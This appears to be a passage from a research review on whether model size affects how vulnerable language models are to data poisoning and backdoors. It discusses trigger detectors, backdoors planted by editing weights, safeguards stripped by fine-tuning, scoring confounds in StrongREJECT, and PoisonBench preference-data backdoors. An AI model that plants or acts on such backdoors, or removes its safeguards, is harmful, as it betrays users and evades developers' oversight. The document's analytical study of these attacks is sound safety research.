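Cui and colleagues tested a detector that examines a model's internal activity as it processes an input. On a backdoored Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, it caught 99% of inputs containing the trigger but also flagged 10% of clean ones. If 1 request in 10,000 contained the trigger, a million requests would produce 99 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. The test covered only this size of model, so it does not show whether detection gets harder as models grow. Searching for triggers should at least take more computation, because each candidate has to pass through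 a larger network.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of research problems, lists the effect of scale on poisoning at different stages of training as an open question. It also warns that an attacker with access to a model's parameters can build backdoors by hand, and that the usual methods for removing poisoned-data backdoors may work much less well on these. Cui and colleagues' edited backdoor partly fits this warning. Later training barely weakened it in the larger model but cut its success rate by about a quarter in the smaller one. The same training reduced the success rate of the backdoor planted with poisoned examples to below 20% in both models.

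Training against the hidden behaviour needs few examples if the developer knows what the behaviour is. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 100 examples to weaken their backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they knew that it made the model answer in German. A developer who takes over someone else's model has to guess what the hidden behaviour is. Standard safety training covers triggers that unlock harmful answers. It is less likely to cover an agent that sends a file to the wrong server, because sending files is part of an agent's normal work.

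## Is model size the cause, or the training recipe and the measurement?

No experiment has yet separated the effect of model size on poisoning from the effects of training settings and scoring. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned models of every size with the same settings. The shared settings are unlikely to explain all of the trend they found, because larger models still tended to score higher in studies that tuned the settings for each model. Scoring is a bigger problem, since a more capable model can get a higher harm score without being more willing to do harm. In an independent benchmark of 22 models, a measure that avoids this problem showed no consistent effect of size.

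### One learning rate for every size

Bowen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of four examples for every openly released model. The same settings can train models of different sizes by different amounts. In a wider model, each unit sums more inputs, so the same small change to every parameter can change the output more.

*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) derives that the best learning rate for full fine-tuning is proportional to 1/width. By this rule, the best rate for a model with a width of 8,192 is a quarter of the best rate for one with a width of 2,048. If both train at the same rate, the larger model may seem to learn more from the poisoned data only because training changed it more.

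However, Bowen and colleagues used LoRA, and the best learning rate for LoRA seems to depend much less on model size. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tried a range of rates on nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using harmless examples from four customers of their company, Baseten. The best LoRA rate was about 0.001 at every size.

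This supports using one learning rate for all sizes, but Bowen and colleagues' rate was 20 times lower. They trained for 6,250 steps, at least ten times as many as in O'Neill and colleagues' main experiment, which would make up for some of the difference. The best rate also varies between experiments. In *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), Llama 2 7B reached an average accuracy of 77.6% with LoRA at a rate of about 0.0002, but only 66.2% at 0.00005. If such a shortfall is larger in small models than in large ones, it could create a size trend. A rate that is too high could create the opposite trend, since O'Neill and colleagues found that larger models became unstable first.

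The learning rate also affects how much safety training a model loses. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that lower rates did less damage to Qwen3-8B's safety. At a rate of 0.00001, the model gave harmful answers 13.9% of the time, even after training on the riskiest part of the dataset. Researchers rarely test different rates because, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), they usually run such experiments once, with fixed settings, due to the cost.

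A learning rate that works for models of every size may still not suit models with different training histories. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to later changes, so fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate eventually does more damage. Two models with the same number of parameters could therefore respond differently to the same poisoned data.

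Tuning the settings separately for each model tests whether fixed settings cause the trend. Hossain and colleagues did this in a small follow-up to their main experiment, again searching for the most damaging settings for each model. After LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 on StrongREJECT and the 8B version scored 0.83. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.81. Under a second attack, which combined fine-tuning with a jailbreak, the two Qwen models scored almost the same, at 0.88 and 0.89.

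Bowen and colleagues' average trend predicts gaps of about 0.14 for the Llama pair and 0.09 for the Qwen pair. The tuned gaps were smaller (0.10, 0.05 and −0.01). But searching for the worst case pushes every model's score towards the maximum of 1, which limits how much scores can differ by size. Schreiber and Goldstein also chose a learning rate for each model, and misalignment still rose with size in their experiment.

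Searching for the learning rate that causes the most harm is a suitable way to test the threat from a deliberate attacker. For poison that gets in through careless curation, a better test would choose each model's learning rate by how well the model learns the harmless part of the dataset, as an honest developer would, and then measure what the model learned from the poison.

### Scores that reward capability

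StrongREJECT, which Bowen and colleagues used to score harmful answers, combines a model's willingness to answer with the quality of the answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Refusal is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. The judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the formula uses these ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

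The combination is deliberate. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced the test, criticizes earlier graders for counting any answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, which exaggerated the danger of jailbreaks that produce vague or useless answers.

Multiplying compliance by answer quality can distort a comparison of model sizes, though. Suppose a small and a large model both comply with 50% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on poisoned data, but the small model's answers have an average quality of 0.4 and the large model's 0.8. The small model scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the large one 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The large model looks twice as vulnerable, although both comply equally often.

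Subtracting each model's pre-fine-tuning score doesn't remove the gap of 0.2 if both models initially refused everything, because both then started at zero. The gap is close to the difference of 0.22 that Bowen and colleagues' results imply between models with 2 and 70 billion parameters. Their trend could therefore come entirely from better answers, entirely from more frequent compliance, or from both.

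The score for political slant has the same weakness. It multiplies how far an answer leans for or against Joe Biden by the sum of its ratings for specificity and persuasiveness. A "somewhat unfavourable" answer scores 0.3 if both ratings are 3 out of 5, and 0.5 if both are 5. A model that writes more specific and persuasive answers therefore seems more biased, even if the opinion it expresses is the same.

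The score for insecure code has a stranger problem. Before rescaling, the published formula is

(1 − refusal) × (vulnerable − 0.5) × (quality − 3)

where "vulnerable" is 1 if the code contains the security flaw and 0 if it doesn't, and quality runs from 1 to 5. Insecure code of the lowest quality gets 0.5 × (−2) = −1, and safe code of the highest quality gets −0.5 × 2 = −1. A weak model that learned the backdoor but wrote bad code would look as safe as an excellent model that had not learned it. The formula may contain a misprint, because the paper describes a useless answer as scoring 0. If the researchers did use it as printed, it could make small models look less vulnerable than they are.

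Refusal rate and the share of code that contains the flaw do not give a model a higher score for better answers. Negative log-likelihood only partly avoids this problem, since a larger model may assign higher probability to any well-written text. Refusal rate still has the defect that StrongREJECT was meant to fix, because a small model that replies with nonsense is counted as not refusing. The clearest approach is to report how often each model complies and, separately, how good its answers are when it does. StrongREJECT's judge already records refusals, so this requires no new training.

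In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured compliance and knowledge separately in Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They removed the models' safeguards in several ways, including fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, but without safeguards compliance was as high as 95%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed these scores.

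The researchers multiplied compliance by accuracy to estimate how dangerous each model was, and this product grew with size. If the smallest and largest models both complied with 95% of requests, the products would be 0.52 and 0.81, and the whole difference would come from the larger model's greater knowledge. The product helps judge how much harm a model could do without safeguards, but it does not show whether larger models are easier to subvert.

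Hossain and colleagues found that, after tampering, Llama 3 models that Meta had trained to follow instructions scored higher than the base versions, most clearly at 1 billion parameters. Refusal rates were similar, so the higher scores seem to have come from better answers.

### Poisoned preference data

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) provides an independent check on the direction of the trend. The researchers poisoned preference data, pairs of better and worse responses. The figures here come from the version they presented in 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

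The researchers planted two kinds of backdoor. In the first, the trigger made a model bring up a particular subject, such as Tesla or immigration. They poisoned 3% of the data and measured how much more often the model mentioned the subject than a clean model trained the same way. In the second, the trigger made answers worse. They poisoned 5% of a different dataset and used another model to score the drop in helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each series, averaged over the four subjects or the four qualities.

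| Series | Parameters | Increase in mentions (percentage points) | Fall in answer quality (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 and 32 billion | 8 and 54 | 16 and 33 |
| Qwen1.5 | 4 and 14 billion | 37 and 82 | 24 and 29 |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 10 and 15 | 13 and 17 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6 and 9 billion | 2 and 1 | 24 and 27 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 and 9 billion | 11 and 9 | 20 and 25 |
| Llama 2 | 7 and 13 billion | 67 and 12 | 20 and 24 |

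The larger model mentioned the subject more often in three series and less often in the other three, and Fu and colleagues conclude that the effect of size is mixed. But answer quality fell more for the larger model in all six series, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if either direction were equally likely.

We would expect this contrast if capability inflated the second measure. When the trigger makes a model give bad answers, quality can drop more if the model's normal answers are better. Counting mentions avoids this problem, and the trend disappears under that measure. However, the two attacks also teach different behaviours and use different data, so the measure may not be the only reason for the contrast.

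The results for mentions are also erratic. Backdoors raised mentions of Donald Trump by 2 points in the smaller OLMo model and 39 in the larger one, but raised mentions of immigration by 36 points in the smaller model and only 6 in the larger. The choice of trigger could matter even more than the subject. In Llama 3 8B, the Tesla backdoor raised mentions by 5 to 97 points, depending on which of eight triggers the researchers used. The result of comparing model sizes with only one trigger might therefore change with a different trigger.

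The choice of preference-learning algorithm also mattered, even in a single model. Fu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with five such algorithms and measured the fall in helpfulness and harmlessness. The average fall was 30 points with direct preference optimisation and 23 with the most resistant algorithm. A developer who used different algorithms for its small and large models could accidentally create a size trend of about 7 points.

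### Do larger models learn harmless behaviour faster too?

Even if a trend held up under better settings and scoring, it might only show that larger models learn everything faster. Bowen and colleagues proposed testing this by comparing harmful with harmless behaviours, but no published study appears to have done so for fine-tuning.

An experimenter could add 50 harmful examples to one copy of a dataset and 50 examples of a harmless habit, such as giving temperatures in kelvin, to another, then fine-tune a small and a large model on each. After training on the harmful examples, the small model might comply with 30% of harmful requests and the large one with 50%. If the harmless habit appears in 40% of the small model's relevant answers and 60% of the large one's, both gaps are 20 percentage points, and the large model's greater learning from any examples is enough to explain the harmful gap.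 If the habit appears in only 45% of the large model's answers, the harmless gap is 5 points, and something else must explain most of the harmful gap, perhaps safety training that is easier to undo.

The two behaviours would need to start at similar rates. Safety training makes compliance with harmful requests unlikely at first, whereas nobody has trained the model to avoid kelvin. If the starting rates differ, the same change in the odds could produce different changes in percentage points. Testing several harmless habits, including some that the experimenter first trained the models to avoid, would help match the starting rates.

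O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 harmless examples. Tripling the number of examples reduced the loss by about 20% at all three sizes on one dataset, and by about 8% on another. The larger models had a lower loss throughout, but they didn't gain proportionally more from extra examples. In Anthropic's tests of learning harmless tasks from prompts, larger models also started out better but didn't learn faster.

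This is a hint that general learning isn't the whole explanation, but the setup is too different from the poisoning experiments to establish that. Bowen and colleagues used at most 100 poisoned examples and scored behaviour, while O'Neill and colleagues used thousands of examples and measured loss. The range from 4 to 14 billion parameters is also narrow, and Bowen and colleagues' trend predicts a difference of only about 0.08 in the harm score across it.

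The answer affects how a developer might defend a model. If safety training is easier to undo in larger models, the developer can try to make that training more robust. If larger models learn everything faster, filtering the data may be more practical than changing the model, because the change would have to stop the model learning from bad data without making it worse at learning from good data.

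### Why the newest models cannot simply join the trend

Plotting vulnerability against size requires a parameter count for every model, but the developers of leading closed models mostly keep theirs secret. If Schreiber and Goldstein's outside estimate for GPT-4o is wrong, for example, that model is plotted at the wrong size, and correcting it would change the trend.

Bowen and colleagues also could not score any of the copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that they had fine-tuned on poisoned harmful-answer data, because OpenAI's moderation system disabled them all. Blocking models for being harmful tends to remove the cases in which poisoning worked best. The system was also inconsistent, blocking copies of GPT-4o mini trained only on harmless passages from books.

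Size can be ambiguous even when the developer publishes it. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model with 30.5 billion parameters, but it uses only 3.3 billion for each token. In O'Neill and colleagues' tests, it performed about as well after fine-tuning as an ordinary model with 8.5 billion. They found that the geometric mean of the total and active counts (the square root of their product) was the best guide to performance for all three mixture-of-experts models they tested. By this rule, Qwen3-235B, one of the two models that became misaligned in both of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, counts as about 72 billion, and Zhan and colleagues' largest coding agent counts as about 10 billion, not much more than their middle one. However, O'Neill and colleagues derived the rule from harmless data, and it may not hold for poisoned data.

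Newer model series also offer fewer clean comparisons between sizes. O'Neill and colleagues chose Qwen3 over more recent Qwen releases because those lack the same size range of ordinary models. Dombrowski and colleagues used Llama models from three releases, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. The 70-billion-parameter model was the only one from 3.3, and it complied with dangerous requests unusually often even before anyone removed its safeguards. A trend line through all five models therefore mixes the effect of size with the effect of whatever Meta changed between releases.

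Developers could close much of this gap without revealing how large their models are. A company could train several sizes with one recipe, poison them all in the same way, and publish the results by relative size, with the smallest model set to 1. Anthropic's comparison of five Claude models came close to this for many-shot jailbreaks, but did not include the ratios between the sizes.
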